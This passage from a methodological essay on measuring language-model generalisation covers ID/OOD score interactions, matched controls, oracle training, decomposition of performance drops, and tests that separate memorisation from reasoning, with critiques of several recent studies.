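A builder with only a plain ID test and an OOD test that makes both changes would report a generalisation gap of 90 − 70 = 20 points. The new coefficients alone cost 6 points and the text alone costs 12. The other 2 points are the interaction, which is the extra loss when both changes come together:

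20 − 6 − 12 = (78 − 70) − (90 − 84) = 2

The new coefficients cost 6 points without the text and 8 with it. Either way, they explain less than half of the gap.

Four scores contain more noise than two. With 500 independent problems in each set, the standard error of the interaction is:

√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 500] ≈ 0.035

The interaction's standard error is 3.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 9 and the interaction can't be distinguished from zero. The two main drops are clearer, at 6 points with a standard error of 2.1 and 12 points with a standard error of 2.3. For an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 2 points, the builder would need about 12,000 problems in each set. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation scores, does this kind of calculation for a simple difference between two scores.

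### A gap that filler hides

In a second invented example, the added tokens are a row of dots between the question and the answer, and the model has to answer without written working:

| | Plain | With dots | Gain from the dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen coefficients | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Unseen coefficients | 45 | 58 | 13 |
| Cost of new coefficients | 15 | 14 | |

If the ID test is plain and the OOD test has the dots, the builder sees scores of 60 and 58, a gap well within chance. But the new coefficients lower the score on plain problems by 15 points, and adding the dots recovers nearly all of that loss. The builder would see this in either row or column of the table, and so also needs the two missing sets, ID problems with dots and OOD problems without them.

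### The interaction depends on the scale

In the first example, whether the added text strengthens the effect of new coefficients depends on whether the increase in errors is measured in points or as a percentage. New coefficients raise the errors from 10 to 16 in 100 on plain problems, and from 22 to 30 in 100 on problems with the added text. The increase is larger with the text in points (8 rather than 6) but smaller as a percentage (36% rather than 60%).

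The mixed model in the GSM-Symbolic rerun uses log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a score *p*. New coefficients lower the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.66 on plain problems, a loss of 0.54, and from 1.27 to 0.85 on problems with the added text, a loss of 0.42. The loss is therefore smaller with the text in log-odds but larger in percentage points (8 points, against 6 on plain problems), so the interaction changes sign between the two scales. With no interaction, the score for new coefficients and added text together would be 72% on the percentage-point scale and about 67% on the log-odds scale. The actual score is 70%.

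*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other when measured in differences, in ratios or in both. If new coefficients and added text both affect accuracy, some interaction between them is almost inevitable, so finding one doesn't prove that the added text interferes with a model's handling of new coefficients.

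Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made a similar argument about psychology experiments. The probability of a correct answer matters only as a measure of some underlying ability, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues remind psychologists that only interactions that cross over are safe from this problem. In the worksheet example, the interaction would cross over if new coefficients lowered accuracy on plain problems but raised it on problems with added text. No rescaling could remove that reversal. For other interactions, the builder should choose a scale before seeing the results and publish all four scores, so that readers can calculate the interaction on another scale.

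### Neutral text and matched problems

Comparing the four scores separates the effect of new coefficients from that of added text, but doesn't show why the text matters. A distractor changes both the content of a prompt and its length. Replacing it with neutral text of equal length in the same position separates these effects. If the model scores 90% on plain problems, 87% with neutral text and 78% with distractors, then about 3 points of the 12-point drop come from length or position and 9 from content. Adding a neutral-text version to both rows turns the four sets into six.

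The builder should count length with the model's own tokeniser, because two sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. The text should also be ordinary prose, since blank space and masked tokens can themselves hurt performance. For dots, the equivalent control is to move them in front of the question.

The plain and added versions should contain the same problems, so that neither set is harder by chance and the comparison is more precise. Suppose the model solves 65 of the 500 seen problems only in the plain version and 5 only with the added text. The text still lowers accuracy by 60/500 = 12 points, but the standard error of that difference is 1.6 points, down from 2.3 with different problems in each version. McNemar's test, the usual test for such pairs, ignores problems with the same result in both versions and checks whether chance could produce a split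 as uneven as 65 to 5.

*The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small models get from written arithmetic to a final answer, ran the same problems under several conditions. On 335 problems, writing the numbers in the working as English words lowered accuracy by only 2.4%, but the drop was significant (*p* = 0.013). With two separate sets of 335 problems instead, and accuracy around 90%, a difference of 2.4 points would be about one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

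Problems with new coefficients can't be paired exactly, because changing the coefficient makes a different problem. The builder can still match the rest, as in the worksheet example, where the seen and unseen equations have the same solution and the same number added.

### Arithmetic, faulty items and templates

Giving the model a calculator, or having it write code as in the GSM-Symbolic rerun, rules out arithmetic errors. Writing code also changes the format, so the model needs the same tool on all four sets. If the drop in accuracy from new coefficients then shrinks from 6 points to 1, arithmetic errors probably caused most of the drop. Larger numbers can also lead the model to choose the wrong steps, which a calculator can't correct.

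A drop that remains when a model has a calculator can also be due to chance. Długosz and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini still did significantly worse on the renumbered problems with one of the two code prompts, but the *p*-value was 0.0495, just under the 0.05 threshold. They tested eight models with four alternative prompts each, and in 32 tests chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

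An independent audit checks for unclear problems and wrong answer keys. Auditors solve a sample from every set, in mixed order, without seeing the answer key or the model's answers. The sample should include problems that the model solved. If the auditors check only its failures, they will discard the ambiguous problems it got wrong and keep those it happened to get right, which raises its score. The auditors should preferably be people, because a language model may reject the same distractors that mislead other language models, a concern in the March 2026 audit.

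Resampling by template keeps the builder from treating near-copies as separate evidence. Suppose 500 problems come from 10 templates with 50 versions each, and a model solves every version of eight templates and none of the other two. If the problems were independent, its score of 80% would have a standard error of 1.8 points. But the model's results are identical within each template, so there are effectively only 10 observations, and the standard error is about 12.6 points.

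To allow for this, the builder draws templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, and keeps all versions of each drawn template from all four sets. The builder then recalculates the four scores and the interaction, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. This works poorly with only 10 templates, so adding templates is better than adding versions of each one.

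The choice of statistical method can change the conclusions. Długosz and colleagues first used a standard significance test that fits the regression once, and found significant results for ten of the 20 models. When they resampled templates, the results for eight models remained significant. The original fit had failed for one of the two models that dropped out.

Paraphrases of one question need the same treatment as versions of one template. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

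### Training a model on the test distribution

None of these controls fully establishes whether the unseen problems are simply harder. The builder can test this directly with an oracle control, training one model on the training split and a second on the test split, then giving both the same test. The second model is the oracle because it has had the most relevant training possible.

Suppose a model trained on coefficients from 2 to 9 scores 92% on the ID test and 60% on coefficients from 10 to 99. If an oracle trained on the large coefficients gets only 65% on the same OOD test, then most of the 32-point gap remains even with training on those coefficients, so either large coefficients are harder or the test contains faulty problems. If the oracle instead scores 90%, the OOD test is about as learnable as the ID test, and the first model does worse on it because its training data left out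 large coefficients.

An oracle can train on the test problems themselves or on separate problems from the same source. Training on the test problems lets the oracle memorise the answers, so a good score might not mean that the test is learnable. Training on separate problems avoids this but requires more problems.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, recommends the version with separate problems. Where it lacks the data for a full oracle, it trains on a mixture from both distributions. In its task of finding wheat heads in photographs, a model trained on European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones, and a model trained on both scored 63.3%. The North American photographs were hard, but more relevant training data still raised the score by almost 14 points.

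In another case, the control showed that a gap in accuracy didn't come from distribution shift. Researchers trained models on records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian carried a weapon, and accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training separate models on the groups and locations with the lowest accuracy did not reduce these differences, so they concluded that the records for some groups and places were probably noisier.

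### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, applied an oracle control to ordinary held-out splits, in which training and test problems come from the same source. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the test problems themselves for the oracle. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG), compares the two models' accuracy on the test split:

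OPG = (accuracy after training on the test split − accuracy after training on the training split) / accuracy after training on the test split

The result is a relative percentage, not a difference in percentage points. After reinforcement learning (RL), it was close to zero. These are the larger model's results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training split | RL on test split | OPG |
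|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler (competition maths) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

The gap also stayed small, at most 1.58%, with a second RL method, with Llama-3-8B, on three other reasoning benchmarks and under different settings. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for models trained with RL, keeping test problems out of training is no longer enough to measure generalisation. Training and test problems may be so alike that the model learns as much from one set as from the other.

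This is a good reason not to treat an ordinary held-out score as evidence about new coefficients or formats. But a near-zero gap doesn't show that the model has failed to generalise, because a model with a fully general method would also do equally well whichever split it trained on. A builder needs an OOD split to distinguish a general method from patterns that both splits share.

The oracle was also weaker than its name suggests. The larger model solved only 74% of the MATH test problems after training on them, so it hadn't memorised all the answers. RL rewards a correct final answer but doesn't show the model a solution to copy. RL on just a tenth of the training problems brought the model to 73.6%, which was most of its gain on MATH. This suggests that RL mainly brought out abilities the model already had, in which case the choice among similar practice problems would matter little.

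Chen and colleagues argue that leaked data in pretraining can't explain the result, because RL improved on the starting models. But this improvement doesn't rule out leakage, because if both splits were in the pretraining data, neither would be new to the model, and RL could still raise its scores on both by a similar amount.

With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the gaps were much larger. For the 7-billion-parameter model, OPG was 34.6% on MATH and 4.7% on GSM8K. But the model used for this comparison, which was trained on worked solutions to the training problems, scored 42.0% on MATH, far below the 68.8% it had scored before fine-tuning. Even the SFT oracle reached only 64.2%. Across the four benchmarks and two model sizes, the models trained on worked solutions always scored below the starting model, and the oracle beat the starting model only once. The fine-tuning had evidently damaged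 the models, so these gaps are poor evidence about how well SFT generalises.

On HeadQA, the SFT oracle's score is identical to the starting model's at both model sizes, 54.96% for the smaller and 52.24% for the larger. One tie could be a coincidence, but two suggest that someone copied the figures.

### Stress tests beyond the held-out split

Chen and colleagues then tested RL-trained models under three larger changes. For the first, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% across all levels. But on the hardest level, the model trained on that level scored 64.0%, about 9 points above the average of the others.

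An average can hide such differences, but this comparison used problems the specialist had already trained on. On new problems from the hardest level, a version of the specialist scored 52.5% and the untrained model scored 50.0%. Scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which corresponds to 40 problems per level, so the difference was one problem. Most of the specialist's lead may therefore have come from familiarity with particular problems. The smaller model gained much more on new hard problems, rising from 22.5% to 47.5% after training on the hardest level.

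In the second test, the researchers measured similarity by converting almost 45,000 problems into numerical representations of their meaning. They trained the models on 2,000 problems that lay close together, then tested them on five groups at increasing distance from those problems. Training raised the larger model's score by 7.25 points on the nearest group but lowered it by 2.5 on the farthest. Each group had 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and is weak evidence that training did harm. The gain fell steadily across the five groups in both models, which is better evidence that the benefit shrank with distance.

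For the third test, Gemini rewrote problems to include a false rule, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones. In one example, the model had to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the false rule the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, so the answer is 3, but the model used the ordinary order and answered 1.

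Three doctoral students audited 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the drop. But only some of the ordinary problems were altered, so the two scores aren't based on the same set of problems. Chen and colleagues also give no score for the untrained model on the altered problems. The test therefore shows that these models often ignored a stated rule, but not that RL made them do so.

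RL generalised well when the shift was to longer problems. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models on generated word problems with one to five steps and tested them on longer ones. RL raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 62% to 94% on ten-step problems and from 44% to 87% on problems with eleven or more steps. SFT sometimes lowered accuracy on the longer problems. These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who changed the subject matter or the rules, because these tests kept the same type of problem and added steps. General statements about "OOD performance" therefore need to specify the kind of shift.

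### Dividing a drop into three parts

If a builder has only the finished ID and OOD tests and can't create new versions or train an oracle, statistical methods can estimate which kinds of problem account for the drop in performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a rise in errors into three parts: more of the hard cases that were already present in training, a changed relation between a case's features and its outcome, and cases that were rare or absent in training.

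Let *z* be the features of a problem, such as its number of steps. Let *r*(*z*) be the model's error rate on ID problems with those features and *r*′(*z*) its error rate on OOD problems with the same features. The method needs a shared distribution, S, made up of the features that both tests contain. If *p*(*z*) and *q*(*z*) are the shares of ID and OOD problems with features *z*, then S gives each *z* a weight proportional to:

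*p*(*z*) · *q*(*z*) / (*p*(*z*) + *q*(*z*))

Writing ID(·), S(·) and OOD(·) for averages over the three distributions, the rise in the error rate is:

OOD(*r*′) − ID(*r*) = [S(*r*) − ID(*r*)] + [S(*r*′) − S(*r*)] + [OOD(*r*′) − S(*r*′)]

The three brackets are the harder cases, the changed relation and the rare or unseen cases. An invented example with the number of steps as the only feature shows how this works:

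| Steps | Share of ID test | Share of OOD test | Share of S | ID error rate | OOD error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 9% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 43% |

The ID error rate is 8% and the OOD error rate is 30%, a gap of 22 points. The average error rate over S is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4% with the ID error rates and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 25 = 15.4% with the OOD error rates. Of the gap, the harder cases account for 10.4 − 8 = 2.4 points, the changed relation for 15.4 − 10.4 = 5 points, and the rare or unseen cases for 30 − 15.4 = 14.6 points.

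With many features, nobody can fill in such a table by hand. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell ID cases from OOD cases and use its predictions as weights, so that a case counts for more if it looks like it came from the other set. Their main example is a model that predicts from census data whether somebody has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. They attributed 0.8 points of the drop to harder cases, 6.3 to a changed relation and 1.4 to rare or unseen cases, with standard errors of 1 point or less.

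The researchers deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. Two people with the same recorded features could therefore have different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another experiment, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The method correctly attributed almost the whole drop, 17.2 points, to cases missing from the training data.

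For maths problems, the result depends heavily on the choice of features. If the coefficient is a feature and the OOD test contains only new coefficients, the two tests don't overlap, and Cai and colleagues warn that their method is then invalid. If the features are only the number of steps and the size of the numbers, the effect of new coefficients is counted as part of the changed relation, along with the effects of wording, distractors and anything else the features omit. The mathematics hasn't changed, so "changed relation" means only that the model does worse on OOD problems with the same feature values.

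*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives a more detailed breakdown with confidence intervals, but it too requires the builder to turn text into numerical features first.

Measures of difficulty can also hide novelty. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) rated the difficulty of images by how uncertain a group of trained networks was about them. Images with high uncertainty accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on new image collections. But networks may be uncertain about an image because their training data contained nothing like it. For reasoning problems, a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of steps, avoids this circularity.

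### A checklist for reporting a split

1. State the training range and the exact change in the test, and whether anyone checked that the test problems were absent from the training data.
2. Publish all four scores, with the number of problems, templates and attempts behind each.
3. Compare prompt length, number size, number of steps and answer frequencies across the sets, and give the score for the best constant answer.
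4. Publish the added text and the results with neutral text of equal length.
5. Use the same problems with and without the added text, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling templates.
6. Name the scale used for the interaction.
7. Describe who audited the problems, what they could see and how many they rejected from each set.
8. Count blank, refused, cut-off and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
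9. Include results with a calculator and from an oracle where possible, and specify whether the oracle trained on the test problems themselves.

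## What a score supports about reasoning and memorisation

A builder who has followed every step of the checklist can say how many points a model loses when the coefficients are new. "The model reasons" and "the model has memorised" are much broader statements, and researchers use them to make several different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Five claims, from narrow to broad

| Claim | Example with 3x + 5 = 26 | Evidence it needs |
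|---|---|---|
| The model did not recite this answer | It also solves 3x + 5 = 29 | A correct answer after an edit that changes the answer, or training data that lacks the problem |
| It applies the method to new values | It solves equations that begin with 7x | Matched problems with seen and unseen coefficients, and a separate count of arithmetic slips |
| It applies the method in new formats | It solves the equation written in words | The same problems in both formats, and a check that the model can read and write the new one |
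| It ignores what is irrelevant | A remark about the worksheet changes nothing | The same problems with and without remarks that people have judged irrelevant |
| It reasons in general | It finds a method that its training did not supply | Success on all of the above, across many kinds of problem |

The claims get broader down the table, but passing one test doesn't imply passing those above it, so each claim has to be tested separately. For example, a model that has stored the answer to 3x + 5 = 26 may recognise the same equation written in words and answer 7, so it can pass a format test without having a method for solving equations.

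A drop in accuracy is weak evidence of memorisation if models that know the method often show a drop too. Suppose 90% of memorising models would lose accuracy on a split, but so would 60% of models with a sound method, because the new problems have larger numbers. A drop then multiplies the odds of memorisation by only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. If better-matched problems cut the 60% to 10%, a drop multiplies the odds by 9. Likewise, a stable score is good evidence of a method only if a memorising model would probably have failed, which isn't the case when a shortcut still works or the training data contains paraphrases of the test.

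A right answer can also follow from wrong working. In *GeoLaux*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,186 geometry problems from Chinese high-school entrance exams and had o4-mini grade every step of other models' solutions. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer to 57.8% of the problems, but only 13.4% of its solutions were correct at every step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91.2% and 77.8%.

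In a manual check, the grader judged 97.2% of individual steps correctly. At that rate, it would judge all six steps of a solution correctly about 84% of the time (0.972⁶), so grading errors could explain much of Gemini's 13-point difference, but they can't explain GPT-4.1's 44-point difference. In proof problems, where the problem states the conclusion, Fu and colleagues found solutions that reached it through obviously false steps.

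### What an ideal reasoner would score

The dispute over GSM-Symbolic is partly about how a model that really reasons would score. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. In a reply to their critics, they apply this definition to a problem and a copy with different names. They say an ideal reasoner should solve the copy with probability 1 if it solved the original and probability 0 if it did not, because names don't affect the mathematics.

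They compare this to a pupil who has mastered grade-school maths but not high-school maths. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the pupil scores 10 out of 20 every time, but it would be misleading to say that the pupil has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people occasionally make mistakes, but believe that these are extremely rare on simple problems, especially with scratch paper.

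Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two tasks, turning the text into a sequence of operations and carrying them out, and count only the first as reasoning. A model could choose the right operations every time and still sometimes add two numbers wrongly, so its score would vary from one set of problems to the next.

The published GSM-Symbolic scores allow a rough test of both positions. Let *m* be a model's average number of correct answers per set of 100 problems, one from each template, and *s* the standard deviation between sets. If the model solves a share *p* of a template's versions, and the versions in a set are drawn independently, that template adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance *s*². Summing over the templates gives the model's chance of solving one version of a problem after solving or failing another:

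after a success: Σ*p*² / Σ*p* = 1 − *s*²/*m*

after a failure: Σ*p*(1 − *p*) / Σ(1 − *p*) = *s*²/(100 − *m*)

Applied to three models' scores, these formulas give the following results, in per cent:

| Model | Average score | After solving another version | After failing another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41 | 69 | 22 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79 | 89 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 69 |

If every problem were equally hard for a model, all three numbers in its row would be the same. If a model met the ideal standard, its numbers in the last two columns would be 100 and 0. Phi-2 and Gemma2-9b-it fall clearly between these two cases. They do much better on problems they have already solved in another version, but they also fail many new versions of those problems. The last column is imprecise because the variance can be estimated only roughly from 50 sets. GPT-4o's figure in that column has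 a standard error of about 14 points.

Arithmetic slips could account for about 7 of the 11 points between Gemma2-9b-it's 89% and a perfect score, judging by its error rate on the equations it wrote. That supports Ivanova and colleagues' position but leaves about 4 points unexplained. Their distinction between choosing operations and carrying them out is also not clear-cut, since the GSM-Ranges experiments found that larger numbers made models choose the wrong operations more often.

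The second half of the ideal standard, a success rate of zero after a failure on the original problem, is harder to defend. A capable solver who makes a mistake on the original should usually solve the next version, so a rate of zero would be a bad sign. GPT-4o's rate of 69% suggests that it makes occasional mistakes, more than that it understands some problems and not others.

Both sides also appeal to how people perform, but neither measured it. Giving pupils several versions of the same problems with the names changed would show what standard to hold models to. For models, a researcher could randomly sample many answers to the same text, then do the same with renamed versions. If a model solves 96% of both, the names make no difference and the errors are slips, but if it solves only 80% of the renamed versions, the names matter.

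### Whether the old answer comes back

A more direct sign of memorisation is a model that repeats the old answer after an edit has made it wrong. If the equation changes from 3x + 5 = 26 to 3x + 5 = 29, the correct answer changes from 7 to 8, but a model that recites the old answer still outputs 7. The test needs a baseline because a wrong answer can match the old one by chance. With 20 equally likely answers, a random wrong answer has a 1 in 19 chance of matching.

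Fu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro change the numbers in 159 of their easier geometry problems, and people checked that everything else stayed the same. Of the five models, two never gave the original problem's answer, two gave it for 1.3% of the problems and GPT-4.1 gave it for 2.5%, or four problems. Accuracy changed by no more than 4.3 points for the four models other than GPT-4.1, on both short and medium-length problems. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models were reasoning and had not memorised the problems.

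These percentages are shares of all the problems, including those the models solved. OpenAI's o3 got only about eight of the edited problems wrong, and in two of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Two cases are too few to show memorisation, but they make up about a quarter of o3's errors, compared with 1.3% of all the problems.

Some edited problems would also be easy for a model that remembered the original answer. In the published example, the given length doubles from 5 to 10 and the angles stay the same, so the new figure is an enlargement of the old one. The answer therefore doubles too, from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2, and a model could get it by recalling the old answer and doubling it.

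Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the old answer much more often in a study of grade-school problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its output, on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model got about a fifth of the problems right on the first attempt without writing any reasoning. It might have worked out these answers internally or remembered them, because GSM8K has been public since 2021.

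To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues took the problems that each model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They then changed one number in each. This table gives the percentage of edited problems for which the largest model gave the old answer:

| Language | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32 | 20 |
| German | 31 | 18 |
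| Japanese | 47 | 26 |
| Swahili | 37 | 22 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly worked out new ones. The rates at which the models gave the old answer overstate how often they recited it. The researchers point out that about 10% of the edits did not change the correct answer, so in those cases the old answer was right. They also report the results over ten attempts. If one match in ten attempts counts, a model with a 3% chance of giving the old answer each time would match on about 26% of the problems (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26).

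Several differences could explain why the rates are so much higher than in the geometry test. The grade-school problems were older and better known, and Liu and colleagues selected the ones most likely to have been memorised. In the left-hand column, the models also could not work through the edited problem before answering. When they wrote out their reasoning, they gave the old answer less often in all four languages.

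Liu and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing the answers. The largest model solved 81% of the reworded English problems without written reasoning and 99% with it, which they see as evidence against memorisation. But a model that has stored an answer may still recognise the problem when it is reworded, as the results for Olmo 3 with semantic duplicates suggest. The 81% is also hard to interpret without a control, because the model had solved each selected problem at least once in ten attempts and might have missed some of them on another attempt even with the original wording.

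If a model doesn't give the old answer to the edited equation, it probably hasn't recited that answer from memory. This supports only the first claim in the table. The model could still have stored the steps "subtract 5, then divide by 3" for equations that begin with 3x + 5. It would then correctly answer 8 to the edited equation but fail on 7x + 5 = 26.

### Real names and invented ones

Memory can help a model without supplying the whole answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. It also includes ten fictitious versions of every text, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept these versions coherent, so if an article mentioned fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the invented numbers also had to add up.

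All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 80.9% to 75.6%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, the drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points, and all were statistically significant. The largest drop in any category was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that required an inference but were not mainly about numbers or dates.

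The models rarely gave the real-world answer to a fictitious question, and it made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to the reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models in some way other than simple recall of the answer.

A model may use memory to correct its mistakes. Suppose it reasons from the text to the right answer 90% of the time, and its knowledge of the Apollo programme lets it fix another 4% of its answers about the real text. It would score 94% on the real text and 90% on the invented one. The model would lose 4 points without ever giving a real-world answer to a fictitious question, so a test that looks for such answers would not detect this use of memory.

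Another possibility is that invented names and numbers make the text harder to read. MemoReason includes questions that only require finding an answer stated in the text. When the answers changed with the text, all nine models did worse on these questions too, six of them significantly. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on them and 8.0 on the reasoning questions, so its difficulty was evidently not specific to reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on finding answers and 7.8 on reasoning, so reading difficulty explains less of its drop in reasoning.

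Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered. Unlike a fully invented text, a half-changed one contains false statements about real people and places, which contradict what the model learned in training. A test that changes only some of the facts in a familiar story may therefore measure how the model handles contradictions as well as how it reasons.

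More written reasoning did not close the gap in scores between real and fictitious texts. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort, and the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest and 4.4 at the highest, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Memorising and learning at the same time

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that memorisation and reasoning can both increase during the same training, although they have so far appeared here as rival explanations of a score. Its puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Zoe says that Noah is a knave, and Noah says that both of them are knaves. Noah can't be a knight, because his statement would then be false. He is therefore a knave and his statement is false, so Zoe must be a knight.

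A small edit can reverse the solution. If Noah says instead that exactly one of them is a knave, then Zoe is the knave and Noah is the knight. Xie and colleagues used edits of this kind to calculate a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small edit)

A model that solves 90% of the original puzzles, and still solves 60% of those after an edit, scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

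After fine-tuning, models solved nearly all of their training puzzles but struggled with slightly edited versions, which suggests heavy memorisation. Fine-tuning also consistently made them better at puzzles they had not seen, so a high memorisation score does not prove that a model has learned nothing else. Measuring what else it has learned requires testing it on new puzzles.

The score has the same weakness as the ideal-reasoner standard, because it counts every inconsistency as memorisation. A model that has memorised nothing but solves any puzzle with 80% probability would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on new puzzles of the same difficulty would correct for this, since the model can have memorised only the training puzzles.

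### Looking in the training data

All of these tests infer what a model has stored from its answers. With an open training set, researchers can check what it trained on. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, did this with OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. The GSM8K training problems were in that data. The GSM8K test problems were not, nor were GSM-Symbolic and GSM1K, a newer collection that imitates GSM8K's style and difficulty. These are the scores of three sizes of the model after reinforcement learning, in per cent:

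| Parameters | GSM8K training problems | GSM8K test problems | GSM1K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 80.2 | 74.3 | 66.6 | 65.7 |
| 13 billion | 85.7 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| 32 billion | 90.1 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

The comparison between GSM8K's training and test problems is the fairest, because they come from the same source. Training on the exact problems raised the smallest model's score by 5.9 points and the largest's by 2.5. The models therefore can't have solved new problems of this kind mainly by recalling the training problems.

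The score gap between the GSM8K test and GSM1K was larger, at 5 to 8 points, although neither was in the training data. GSM1K may be somewhat harder. The training data may also contain paraphrases of GSM8K test problems, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge their exact-text matching can miss. "Unseen" here means that the developers did not include the dataset. This is better evidence than simply assuming the model never saw the problems, but it does not guarantee that.

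Ye and colleagues also infer that the models had moved beyond memorisation, because most of them scored higher on the unseen GSM8K test than on MetaMath, which was in the training data. But MetaMath is probably just harder. The largest model had trained on both MetaMath and the GSM8K training problems, and it scored 18 points lower on MetaMath.

Training data mattered far more for facts. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the largest model got 80% to 83% right when the facts were in its training data and about 44% when they concerned events after its release. This difference is exaggerated because Ye and colleagues removed every unseen question that any of the three models had answered correctly in open form. A large difference is still to be expected, since reasoning cannot reveal the result of an election held after training, whereas the solution to a new equation follows from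 the equation.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for the pretraining documents behind individual answers from two models. It applied influence functions, which estimate how much a training document changes the probability of a model's output, to five million documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple maths questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results.

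Many of the influential documents showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or a piece of code. They also tended to influence answers to other questions that required the same procedure. This is evidence that the models had learned a procedure from examples and applied it to new numbers. However, the method is approximate. It also covered only five million documents, a small part of a pretraining set, so an answer could still have been in the rest.

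These results weaken the contrast that Mirzadeh and colleagues draw between genuine reasoning and replicating steps from training data. A pupil who learns to find a slope from worked examples also replicates their steps. The second claim in the table depends on how far the procedure carries over to new values. Unseen coefficients test this directly, because a model that can use the procedure only on problems that closely resemble the examples will fail on them.

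### Problems that nobody had solved

Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition of reasoning requires a novel goal, so it is hard to apply to a model whose training data is unknown. The same correct solution would count as reasoning if the problem was new to the model, but might not if the model had seen the problem before. Open problems in mathematics largely avoid this difficulty, because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found.

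In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had been open problems. They could not have recited these proofs, so the claim that language models can only recite is false. The weaker claim that they copy the solution to a similar problem and change the details is also hard to maintain when mathematicians who knew the similar solutions had failed to solve the problem. The systems relied on known definitions, lemmas and techniques, as human mathematicians do. A literature search is needed to rule out the main alternative, an earlier proof that everyone had overlooked.

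A computer-checked proof is also better evidence than a correct final number. GeoLaux shows that a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, but a checked proof contains none. If the formal statement matches the original problem, grading also avoids errors in the answer key and disputes over whether a distractor is relevant.

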